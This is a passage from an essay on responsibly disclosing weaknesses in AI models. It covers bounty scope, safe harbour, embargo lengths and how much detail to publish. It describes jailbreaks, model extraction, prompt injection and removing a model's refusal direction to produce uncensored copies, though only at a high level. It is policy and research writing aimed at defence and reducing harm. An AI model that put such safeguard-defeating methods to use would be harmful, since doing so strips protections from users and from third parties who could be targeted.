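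CERT, MITRE and the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already coordinate the disclosure of ordinary software flaws, have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities too. Longpre and colleagues think AI researchers use them too little. If a weakness affects six companies, asking CERT to coordinate is probably easier for the finder than negotiating with each one separately.

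### What developers exclude

Few developers have programmes that clearly accept reports of the weaknesses interpretability researchers are most likely to find. Only 48 of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table shows how often those policies included or excluded some of the main types of vulnerability.

| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
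|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues' list of types does not include weaknesses in a model's internal workings. A finder would have to describe such a weakness by its effect. For a weakness in a refusal circuit, the nearest match is jailbreaking, which eight policies exclude and only three accept. A weakness that exposed private data would be much easier to report, whatever its internal cause.

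Developers gave several reasons for these limits. Eight companies excluded problems with no demonstrable effect on security, and seven excluded behaviour they regarded as normal for a language model. Five wanted problems they could reproduce consistently. Google said that jailbreaking affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it might be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly".

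These are fair reasons not to pay for every report. A bounty programme rewards people for finding distinct faults that engineers can confirm and repair, and a developer that paid for each prompt that got past a safeguard might pay thousands of times for one underlying problem. They are weaker reasons for dismissing reports altogether, because an interpretability finding could explain why all those prompts work, which a developer without a fix needs to know. The claim that jailbreaking affects only the user's own session also leaves out the people the user might harm with the answer.

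Some developers make this distinction themselves. Google sends many problems of this kind to a separate abuse programme, and Anthropic invites reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. Some companies that don't pay for reports of AI flaws still accept them through another channel. A finder whose report falls outside a bounty programme should look for a safety contact before assuming the developer doesn't want it. Longpre and Appel argue that developers should extend their bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness.

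### Confidentiality and the right to publish

A finder who submits a report can lose the right to publish. Nir Chako, a researcher at the security company Pentera, described such a case in the tech publication The Stack. He reported a vulnerability in widely used software, and the vendor confirmed it and rated it highly severe. The vendor then told him that by submitting the report he had agreed to terms that barred him from ever disclosing the vulnerability. It gave him no date for a fix and said it would not issue a CVE identifier. When he asked whether reporting it another way would have changed the result, the vendor said no.

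Chako argues that companies increasingly use disclosure programmes to control researchers and avoid bad publicity. Customers then can't know they are exposed, while an attacker may find the same flaw independently. He wants rules that stop companies from using contracts to hide confirmed vulnerabilities and that let researchers publish after a reasonable period. He gives only his own side of one case involving ordinary software and does not name the company, so his account can't show how common such contracts are.

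Major AI developers seem to be more open. Longpre and colleagues found that the vulnerability programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make some provision for public disclosure. But according to Piao and colleagues, 44 per cent of the policies that mention AI contain no guidelines on disclosure, so a finder may not know what the company will allow. Developers have legitimate reasons for some confidentiality. A report may contain customers' data or details of the model's design, and publishing before a fix is ready can put users at risk. These reasons justify delaying publication or removing particular details, but not a permanent ban on describing the weakness.

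An interpretability researcher has more to lose from such a ban than most bounty hunters, who may be satisfied with the payment. A paper on a refusal mechanism may contain a year's work, and its general method may be far more valuable than the weakness it exposed in one model. The researcher should therefore read the terms before sending anything. If they restrict publication, the researcher can ask for written permission to publish or report the weakness through a coordinator that allows publication.

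### Safe harbour

Researchers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and Appel warn that developers' terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and that these terms, read broadly, could cover legitimate research. They want developers to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published rules for testing. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18 per cent of the others. On those figures, about a fifth of the 264 companies offered it. Transluce's exception for uncooperative developers could therefore apply to a large majority of AI companies, although model providers tend to have more complete policies than the rest.

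Much interpretability research can avoid these risks because researchers can study open-weight models on their own computers. Lent and colleagues say that security researchers do not usually need a vendor's consent to test software that runs locally, even if the testing violates the licence. The risk arises when a researcher checks whether a hosted model has the same weakness. This requires sending the model requests meant to defeat its safeguards, which may look like an attack to the developer's monitoring staff. Without safe harbour, a cautious researcher may skip the test and publish without knowing which companies to warn.

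United States law offers researchers limited protection. In 2022, the Department of Justice updated its guidelines to say that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. As Lent and colleagues note, this is a prosecution policy, not a legal exemption. Some research may therefore still be unlawful, and the guidelines do not prevent a company from suing.

New state AI laws still lack a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, found none in the ten bills from seven states that it reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York, had become law by August 2026. They place duties on large developers and create no offences for researchers.

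Disclose.io is mainly concerned about people who use a model to test other systems. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even when the user has permission for the test. Disclose.io says this is an inference and acknowledges that the bills apply only to harm on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so an authorised test does not count. However, that law does not forbid developers from treating authorised tests as misuse.

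The bills are less directly relevant to researchers who test the model itself. But a hosted model might still refuse to help an interpretability researcher write code for an experiment on a safeguard, or its developer might flag the researcher's account.

### When the finder works for the developer

Many of these obstacles disappear when the finder works for the developer. An employee does not need to search for a contact, satisfy a bounty programme or ask for safe harbour, and the developer can repair the model before anyone publishes. However, the developer also decides whether anyone publishes at all, so outsiders may never learn about the weakness.

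The people to notify are then outside the company. If the weakness comes from a training method that other developers use, they need the warning as much as they would if an academic had found it. An employee would normally need the employer's permission to warn them, and the employer may prefer to strengthen its own model and leave its rivals exposed. Anthropic's 2023 proposal was meant for findings like these. It would be more dependable if companies agreed in advance which kinds of weakness they would share, because the decision would then not depend on how embarrassing or valuable a particular finding was.

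Contract researchers have less freedom than independent researchers and less influence than staff. They are best off negotiating before they receive access, when they can still refuse the work. They should ask for the right to publish and for permission to warn other developers if they find that a weakness also affects models other than the client's.

When an employee of one company finds a weakness in another company's open-weight model, the model's developer is entitled to the same notice an academic would give. However, the finder's employer may benefit if its rival looks careless. Giving notice and recording the date would help counter the suspicion that the company published the finding to damage a competitor.

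Staff may also learn of a weakness through peer review. Lent and colleagues recount the dilemma of an employee who reviews an anonymous manuscript that reveals a severe vulnerability in the employer's software. Telling the company could protect many users, but it would betray the authors' trust in the review process. Either choice is morally defensible. Authors can spare reviewers this choice by notifying the company before submitting the paper.

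## How long to wait

A private report starts an embargo. If the finder sets no end date, the developer effectively decides when, or whether, the public hears of the weakness. Most disclosure policies therefore set the length of the embargo in advance, in days. Those lengths come from software, where developers usually fix a flaw within weeks or a few months, and they suit some weaknesses in AI models much better than others.

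### Why an embargo has a fixed end

An embargo gives the developer time to repair a weakness before attackers can read about it, and a fixed end date encourages the developer to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors choose when a flaw would be made public. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it publishes whether or not the vendor has finished the fix. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of them in time, counting short extensions. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons too.

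A deadline also matters because people other than the finder and the developer may know about the weakness. Project Zero has evidence that attackers regularly find the flaws its researchers report, so a developer that is slow to fix a flaw may be leaving users exposed without realising it.

One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that each of its reports typically covers only part of what an attack requires, and that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could have managed without the report. This argument is less convincing for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a finding about an open-weight model's internals can already be nearly an exploit.

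CERT/CC, a long-established US coordinator, has another reason for publishing without a fix. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, finders who see no responsible disclosure often feel they must publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act. A predictable publication date gives them a reason to wait.

### The usual periods

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, even if no patch existed, and it still does so. It considers 45 days hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter period would help.

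Academic security conferences have adopted similar periods. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025 considers 45 to 90 days' notice consistent with researchers' ethical obligations, according to its policy as quoted in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024). The policy links to CERT/CC for the 45-day figure and to Project Zero for the 90-day figure.

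| | Time from notice to publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious; longer if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system |
| Project Zero, 2025 rules | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that arrives in time | Up to 14 more days if the vendor commits to a fix by then; 7 days in total if attackers are already using the flaw |
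| IEEE Security and Privacy 2025 | 45 to 90 days | Longer only if the developer gives convincing evidence that the flaw was previously unknown and the full repair needs more time |
| Lent and colleagues | 60 to 90 days | None stated |
| Transluce | Generally no more than 60 days | Longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort |

Only the last two rows concern AI models specifically, and neither Transluce nor Lent and colleagues support their figures with repair times for models. The waiting periods are also somewhat flexible. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* advises both sides to treat a stated period as the start of a negotiation. Project Zero is stricter, but by mid-2025 it had extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. A weakness that comes from how a developer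 trained a model is more like those flaws than an ordinary programming error.

Conferences also differ on when researchers should tell the vendor. IEEE lets them submit a paper first, provided they describe their plans and leave enough time before publication. The USENIX Security conference, which sets no fixed period, expects them to tell the vendor as soon as they discover the flaw unless they can justify a delay. The USENIX rule suits AI research better, because researchers often post a preprint long before the conference publishes the paper, and an embargo that runs until the conference protects nobody once the preprint is online.

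### What repairing a model involves

For software, anyone can check how long repairs take. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* log for 2026 listed repair times for 57 flaws as of 3 November. The median was 42 days, and 19 of the repairs took 30 days or less. Six other flaws had passed their deadline without a fix. Reports still within their deadline could raise the median later.

Nobody appears to publish a similar log for AI models, so estimates have to rely on individual cases and on the kind of repair the developer chooses.

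The developer can change the interface by restricting what users can send to the model or what they get back. This leaves the model unchanged and takes effect for every customer at once. The engineering may take only days, but customers who depend on a restricted feature may need longer to adapt.

The developer can add a filter, which may be a check on requests or answers, or a probe that reads the model's activations. Blocking a few known strings is quick. ChatGPT appeared to be patched against the glitch tokens eight days after their discoverers published a follow-up post. A filter for a whole class of requests probably takes weeks, because the developer has to collect examples, train the filter and check that it doesn't block too many legitimate users.

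Retraining changes the weights so that the model no longer has the weakness. Lent and colleagues warn that this can be prohibitively expensive. They cite LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found images of child sexual abuse. Its creators took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk that the models would produce illegal material. Even a company willing to pay for retraining would have to test the new model for lost abilities and new weaknesses. The whole process is more likely to take months than weeks, and many developers would presumably leave the fix until the next planned version.

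Small edits to the weights can be much faster. The decoy defence for the refusal direction takes about two minutes of computing, but researchers needed more than two years to come up with it. So the time a repair takes depends heavily on whether anyone already knows how to make it.

Interface limits and filters run on the developer's servers, and retraining produces a new file, so none of these repairs changes weights that people have already downloaded. For an open-weight model, an embargo can protect only the hosted versions and future releases.

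### A weakness that two companies could fix

The embargo worked largely as intended in a case from the winter of 2023–24. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an ordinary customer could recover the whole final layer of some hosted models, though not the rest of the model. Their work revealed facts about the models' internals that the developers had kept secret, although it was not interpretability research, since it did not study how the models worked.

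According to a post that accompanied the paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had known the basic method since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They tested it in November and notified companies in December. Google changed its service after what they described as a standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later that month. For these dates to fit, the first notices must have gone out in the first days of December.

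The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They published the method and the internal sizes of some older models that OpenAI had retired, but withheld the sizes of two newer ones at OpenAI's request.

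Both companies addressed the weakness by changing their interfaces to restrict the use of two optional features together. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both features made the attack ten times cheaper, so the restriction made it more expensive but not impossible. They also suggested redesigning the model's final layer, adding noise to its output and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. Each had drawbacks, such as making the model less efficient or less useful, and they noted that attackers can often evade detection systems.

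Both companies finished close to the deadline, but that doesn't show that restricting two features takes three months of work. The change may have been difficult, customers may have needed time to adapt, or nobody may have hurried. The researchers also had unusually good access, since most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. An outsider with the same finding might have waited longer for a reply.

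Another group independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues mention this to argue that attackers would probably have found the weakness too. It also shows that someone else can make the same discovery during an embargo of a few months.

### How much exposure an embargo prevents

The value of an embargo depends on how soon the developer can make a repair and how soon somebody else finds the weakness. Suppose a hosted model takes T days to repair, and others rediscover the weakness at an average rate of r a day. If the finder publishes at once, attackers can use the weakness for all T days. Under an embargo, they can use it only from the day of rediscovery until the repair. If somebody rediscovers it on day x, the exposure lasts T − x days, and if nobody does so in time, there is none. Averaging over all the days on which rediscovery might happen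 gives

expected exposure = ∫₀ᵀ (T − x) · r e^(−rx) dx = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

The subtracted term, (1 − e^(−rT))/r, is the average number of days the weakness stays secret. The following table uses invented numbers. A rate of 0.01 means one rediscovery every 100 days on average, and a rate of 0.05 means one every 20 days.

| Days needed for repair | Exposure if published at once | Exposure under embargo, r = 0.01 | Exposure under embargo, r = 0.05 |
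|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 days | 4 days | 14 days |
| 45 | 45 days | 9 days | 27 days |
| 90 | 90 days | 31 days | 70 days |

If a repair takes 45 days, the embargo prevents about four fifths of the exposure at the lower rediscovery rate, but only two fifths at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, doubling the repair time to 90 days more than triples the exposure, because attackers have longer to find the weakness and then longer to use it.

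The formula assumes that rediscoveries happen independently and at a constant rate, and that everyone who rediscovers the weakness is an attacker or will tell attackers. Many of these people are honest researchers, so the formula overstates the exposure under an embargo. It also assumes that every day of exposure is equally bad, although publication informs far more people than a single rediscovery does. Correcting either of these last two assumptions would strengthen the case for waiting.

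Other assumptions in the formula favour the embargo. One is that no attacker knows of the weakness on the day of the report. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one does, the expected exposure for a 45-day repair at the lower rate rises from about 9 days to 16. The formula also assumes that the repair works completely and takes equally long whether or not the public knows about the weakness, but public pressure can speed up a slow company. Immediate publication would lead to less expected exposure than the embargo if it shortened the repair from 45 days to fewer than 27 at the higher rate, or fewer than 9 at the lower rate.

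### When no repair exists

If nobody knows how to repair the weakness, T is infinite and an embargo can only postpone the exposure. An embargo of L days postpones it by an average of (1 − e^(−rL))/r days. For a 45-day embargo, that is 36 days at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one. Even permanent secrecy would postpone it by an average of only 1/r days, or 100 days at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one.

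A delay of a few weeks is valuable if the developer uses it to restrict access, watch for abuse or postpone a release. If the developer plans to do nothing, waiting mostly keeps customers uninformed. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the technical details without waiting for the deadline. For most weaknesses in a model, a finder could reasonably do the same when the developer refuses to act. The exception is a weakness that gives attackers substantial new help in causing severe harm, because the developer's refusal does not make publication any safer.

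### When users could protect themselves

Immediate publication also becomes more attractive if some of the people at risk can protect themselves on the day they hear of the weakness, for instance by switching to another model. Under an embargo, they don't know to do this, even after an attacker has rediscovered the weakness. With a 45-day repair and the higher rate of rediscovery, immediate publication causes less exposure on average if more than about 40 per cent of the people at risk can protect themselves. At the lower rate, the threshold is about 80 per cent.

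Publishing a weakness early can help users protect themselves, but the people at risk are not always users. If a coding assistant overlooks certain security holes, the companies that use it are at risk, and they can have a person check the code. If a model's safeguard fails to stop it from helping with fraud, the victims may never have used the model and can do nothing with a paper about its refusal circuit. Most weaknesses in safeguards against misuse are of this kind, so the benefit of warning users is a weaker argument for publishing them early.

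### Faster rediscovery in 2026

In 2026, security researchers reported that AI tools were making software embargoes less effective. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes several cases collected by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. When he reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, he used a language model to turn the published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days.

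Anand's account also describes an embargo that failed. A researcher had agreed with the distributors of Linux, a widely used operating system, to keep a flaw private for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, and none of the distributors had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has complained of "enormous duplication" in security reports because different people find the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes him alongside others who say that poor reports are delaying the handling of good ones. Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* describes a team of seven that reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025 and found more than 50 in three weeks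 in 2026 with ChatGPT's help. Apple's limit on open reports per researcher at first stopped the team from submitting five of them. Such delays make the start date of an embargo important. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so the period continues even if a report is blocked or unanswered.

Eleven reports in six weeks is roughly 0.25 a day. At that rate, if a flaw took 45 days to repair, an embargo would keep it secret for about 4 days on average and leave 41 days of exposure. The figure is only illustrative, because Anand chose a striking example and the people he knew about reported the flaw rather than exploiting it. But he reasonably asks how many others found it and said nothing.

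Some organisations are shortening their deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for all others. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Project Zero will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic and Project Zero both say AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and Anthropic adds that models can now help write the fixes.

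Not everyone agrees with the new deadlines. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro that maintainers will become exhausted and eventually give up. Vendors would also have to become much faster, since two thirds of the completed repairs in Project Zero's 2026 log took longer than 30 days. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process built on human trust, despite the speed of AI. By contrast, in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks embargoes now matter much less because attackers can ask their own models to find the same flaws. He adds that attackers probably share the defenders' main difficulty, working out which of the many suspected flaws are real.

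### Does this apply to interpretability findings?

All of this evidence concerns ordinary software, so it doesn't measure how often people rediscover weaknesses inside AI models. The lessons probably apply best to open-weight models, because anyone can examine them with the same public methods, as in the situation Torvalds describes. Several groups had worked on related directions before the refusal direction became public. If AI tools make such experiments cheaper to run, rediscovery should speed up for AI models too, although nobody has shown by how much.

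Outsiders cannot run those experiments on a hosted model, so they are less likely to rediscover a mechanism inside it. But an attacker who sends thousands of automated requests may find an input that defeats the safeguard without learning why it works. The finder should therefore estimate r from how easily someone could discover the harmful effect, rather than how easily they could repeat the analysis that explained it.

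How quickly attackers exploit patches is less relevant. Anand could turn React's patches into an exploit because anyone can read the changed code. A company that repairs a hosted model doesn't publish the change, so outsiders can only notice that the model behaves differently. An attacker can compare an open-weight model's new weights with the old ones, but has little reason to do so while the old version is still available and still has the weakness.

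The case for 30-day deadlines in software also depends partly on faster repairs, and there is no comparable evidence that AI has made models quicker to repair. A finder who copied those deadlines might publish while a developer willing to fix the weakness was still testing a filter. Waiting much longer is also risky if others are likely to find the weakness.

If a filter or an interface change could block a weakness in a hosted model, an embargo of 45 to 60 days seems a reasonable starting point. If the only lasting fix is retraining, the finder can ask for a temporary filter within that time and agree to wait longer if the developer offers a dated plan and reports progress. Evidence that attackers are already using the weakness should shorten the embargo to days, as it does for software. With an open-weight model, the finder can ask when the next version is due and allow the developer a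 few weeks to test it.

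## How much detail to publish

An embargo determines when the public learns of a weakness, but the finder also has to decide how much detail to publish. This decision matters most when there will be no fix to wait for. A researcher can report that a monitor misses certain requests without publishing those requests, or describe how a safeguard fails without releasing the tools that revealed the failure.

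### What each level of detail gives away

The table lists seven things a finder might publish about a weakness in a safeguard and what each adds for three kinds of reader.

| Published | Defenders | Replicators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the weakness exists | Can look for it, restrict the model or switch to another | Have nothing to test yet | Have a reason to search |
| Its mechanism | Can judge which other models may share it and start on a repair | Have a hypothesis to test | Know where to look, if they can see inside the model |
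| Aggregate results | Can judge how urgent it is | Have figures to compare with their own | Learn which models are weakest |
| Exact components | Can examine those parts of the same model | Can test the specific claim | May have nearly an exploit if the weights are public, but little otherwise |
| Code | Can run the test on their own models | Can repeat the work quickly and find mistakes in it | Need less skill |
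| Trained tools | Save the cost of training them | Can rule out differences in training as the cause of a different result | Save the same cost |
| Working inputs | Can reproduce the failure and test a repair | Can check each outcome for themselves | Can use them at once, with no expertise |

How dangerous each disclosure in the table is depends on whether outsiders have the model's weights, so the danger does not increase steadily down the table. Outsiders can do little with the names of components in a hosted model, but anyone can paste in a working prompt. With an open-weight model, naming the components may be more dangerous, because altering the right ones can weaken the safeguard in general, while a prompt may work on only one topic.

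The finder can send the developer more detail privately, as Transluce's policy allows, so the public version does not have to include everything the developer needs. But defenders the finder can't identify will learn only what the public version contains.

### What researchers withheld in 2026

Interpretability researchers who withheld something in 2026 mostly withheld the prompts given to a model or the answers it produced. They usually published what they had found about the model's internals.

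In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), Wagle, Uddin and colleagues compared a model's internal computation on ordinary prompts and on prompts meant to defeat its safeguards. They acknowledged that describing successful attacks could help people design stronger ones, so they left the most effective prompts out of the released dataset. They considered the remaining risk small because other researchers had already documented the same strategies. They shared their code and said they would share their trained interpretability tools. But the paper itself includes some of the prompts that worked, which undoes much of the benefit of removing them from the dataset.

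Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied features that refusal depends on but that other features can keep inactive. They accepted that their findings could inform attacks as well as defences. To limit the risk, they used an existing public attack instead of inventing one, reported features and aggregate statistics instead of prompts designed to work on many models, and cut harmful answers short in their examples. They still named individual features and gave all their experimental settings. The models, interpretability tools and prompts they used were already public.

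Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, withheld much more. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) includes neither the prompts nor the models' answers, and describes the prompt template only at a high level because publishing it in full would make the harmful behaviour easy to reproduce. The paper proposes interpretability research to explain the weakness but does not report any, so the group had no internal components to disclose. It did publish a success rate for each of the 26 models tested, which helps both customers comparing products and attackers choosing a target.

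Other researchers acknowledged the risk without withholding anything a reader would need. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), another study of refusal, focuses on aggregate findings because people could misuse a detailed analysis, according to its ethics statement. But according to its reproducibility statement, it also provides the intervention protocols, evaluation prompts and results for each configuration.

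Two more studies of refusal give reasons for publishing. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) argues that the scientific value outweighs the risk, and notes that similar findings are emerging elsewhere in the field. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) argues that the technique it studies requires access to a model's weights, whereas people can already defeat safeguards with prompts alone.

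The pattern in these papers makes sense, though there are too few of them to show what is typical. Withholding prompts is a sensible precaution in research on prompt-based attacks, where the prompt is the exploit. It protects less in interpretability research on open-weight models, because someone who can alter the relevant components may not need a special prompt.

### Can readers check the science without the harmful parts?

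The main argument for withholding details is that readers can check the science without the harmful parts, and it is most convincing for a model's harmful answers. To check whether a feature contributes to refusal, a reader needs to know that the model complied, but does not need the full dangerous instructions. Somebody still has to judge whether each answer was harmful. Swain and Dutta used an AI model for this, and found that other AI judges agreed closely on which attacks had succeeded but less closely on how to separate refusals from harmless responses. A sceptic can repeat their experiment with the public prompts and judge the new answers independently.

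Withholding the prompts hinders replicators more. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of how models judge evidence, is unusually clear about this problem, although it is not about interpretability or attacks. Its public archive contains summary data and the code for drawing the figures, which supports "regeneration of aggregate figures, not full replication". Redrawing the figures can expose mistakes in the arithmetic or plotting, but not whether the researcher labelled the underlying answers correctly.

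Icaro Lab's results have the same limitation. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 40 prompts by hand and reported an average success rate of 71.3 per cent. Three AI judges labelled the answers, and people checked a 5 per cent sample. Another team could write 40 new prompts from the published description. But if those prompts succeeded only half the time, the team could not tell whether Icaro Lab had labelled answers too generously or had written better prompts.

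Readers can't resolve an apparent discrepancy in the published tables. One table gives an overall rate of 71 per cent for all 40 prompts. Three others give 71.3 per cent but are captioned as covering only the ten most effective prompts. The captions may be wrong, and anyone with the labelled answers could quickly check.

Sometimes the riskiest material to publish is also the most informative. Wagle and colleagues' main analysis used 30 attack prompts, only four of which succeeded. They found a correlation of 0.46 between success and one measure of how much the model's internal computation had changed. When they included more of the model's layers, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the poor quality of their tools in some of the added layers. The result depends so heavily on the four successes that a sceptic would want to examine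 them first, but a dataset that left out the most effective prompts would be of little use for this.

Bisconti and colleagues say that qualified professionals can reproduce their set-up from what they published. If so, a qualified attacker can too. Withholding details this way excludes readers who lack the skill, whatever their intentions. That may still be worthwhile, since most people who would misuse a finding are not experts, but it can't both fully protect the public and leave the science fully open to checking.

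### Recomputing what a paper leaves out

Researchers can keep a collection of prompts private, but an interpretability result about an open-weight model is harder to withhold. Anyone with the weights and a description of the method can recompute it.

Barez and colleagues present the refusal direction as a standard tool that is simple to construct. If its discoverers had published their method but withheld the directions they had calculated for particular models, competent readers could have recalculated them. Swain and Dutta could likewise have left out the names of the features they found. But everything else needed to find those features was public, so the omission would have inconvenienced honest readers and only delayed a skilled attacker.

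The best reply is that using a published method still takes time and skill. Uncensored models surged only after someone wrote a program that removes the refusal direction with one command, long after the idea became public. Many people evidently had the weights and could have read the method, but did not use it until someone else had done the programming.

Withholding a tool limits how many people can produce altered models more than it limits how many can use them. Suppose 1,000 people want the same model without its safeguards. Ten could remove the safeguards by following a published description, 100 could do it with working code, and all 1,000 could do it with a one-command program. If the researchers publish only the description, 990 people cannot remove the safeguards themselves. But if one of the other ten uploads an altered copy, all 1,000 can download it.

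Withholding the code still delays altered copies somewhat, because someone has to repeat the work for each new model. If only ten people can do that work, rather than 1,000, an altered copy of the latest release may take longer to appear, or nobody may alter the less popular models.

The protection from withholding code may also be weakening as AI models get better at programming. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter) argues that AI agents have sharply reduced the skill needed to develop or use hacking tools. It adds that language models can turn a finished program back into readable source code, which blurs the difference between releasing a program and releasing its code. If a coding assistant can build a working tool from the methods section of an interpretability paper, withholding the code protects less than it did in 2024. Nobody appears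 to have measured how long a coding assistant takes to do this.

Happe and colleagues also point out that attackers and defenders have unequal resources. Research that slightly reduces the resources needed for an attack can therefore be alarming, even if it contains nothing scientifically new. This counts against the common defence that a paper only repeats what experts already know.

There is less reason to withhold a detail that outsiders can recompute. This argument is strongest for the names of components in an open-weight model when the method is public. It is weaker for trained tools that took months of computing, or for prompts that somebody spent weeks refining. It mostly fails for a hosted model, because outsiders don't have the weights.

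For an open-weight model, it usually seems reasonable to publish the mechanism, the aggregate results and the components, but hold back one-command tools, altered models and working inputs. Whether to publish ordinary research code should depend on how much work it would save an attacker. If the weakness is in a hosted monitor, the finder should also keep the components out of the paper until the company has changed the monitor. A finding that would substantially help people cause severe harm may justify withholding the method as well, since withholding the components alone would protect very little.

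### Who gets the rest

Some researchers try to keep replication possible by sharing the withheld material on request. Icaro Lab invites requests from researchers with a legitimate scientific interest, but decides case by case and grants access "solely at our discretion". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of coded language that people use to avoid detection, offers its full data and code to qualified researchers with a documented agenda in safety or harm reduction. The archive for *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* does not promise to release anything on request.

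Access on request is better than permanent secrecy, but it often lets the people whose result is being tested decide who can test it. A team may refuse a critic because it doubts the critic can keep the files secure, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a refusal to face scrutiny. Well-known laboratories will probably find it easier to prove a legitimate interest than students or independent researchers will. An attacker can also write a plausible request, and the team cannot take the files back after sending them.

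Conferences largely let researchers decide how much detail to publish. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about whether releases with a high risk of misuse have safeguards, such as usage rules, restricted access or filters. Researchers can answer "not applicable" if they believe their paper poses no such risk. NeurIPS also accepts papers whose data and code are not public.

This was a reasonable answer for *ScopeSAE* (2026), which introduced a general method for finding features and released only research code. Wagle and colleagues gave the same answer, even though they had explained in reply to the previous question that they withheld prompts because of the risk of misuse. They may have meant that the material they released was safe, but a reviewer who read only the safeguards answer would not learn that they had made a decision about misuse.

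A fairer arrangement would have a custodian outside the research team hold the material and decide who gets access. The custodian could publish its criteria and report how many requests it refused. It could also let replicators run their analysis on the custodian's computers and take away only the results, so sensitive files never leave its control. This would cost money, and a small team may have nobody to ask. Such a team could at least publish its own criteria and ask one outside researcher to review refusals.

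### What papers on AI hacking agents released

The best available count of release decisions comes from research on AI agents for hacking, a related field. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, later revised) records what researchers released with 54 papers in that field.

| Release decision | Papers |
|---|---|
| Released the source code | 21 |
| Withheld the code but printed offensive prompts | 6 |
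| Withheld the code or restricted access, citing security | 4 |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 |

Half of the 54 papers came with code or prompts that attackers could use directly. In the other 27, the only concrete countermeasure Happe and Cito found was withholding such material, and they counted it only in the four papers that gave security as the reason. They found no concrete countermeasure in the remaining 23, whose researchers may have kept the code private out of caution, for commercial reasons, or because they never tidied it up for release.

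Researchers who published code or prompts were no less attentive to misuse. They acknowledged dual use in 19 of their 27 papers, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. Happe and Cito found countermeasures, including general security advice, in 11 of the papers with a release and seven of those without one. With so few papers, that difference could easily be chance.

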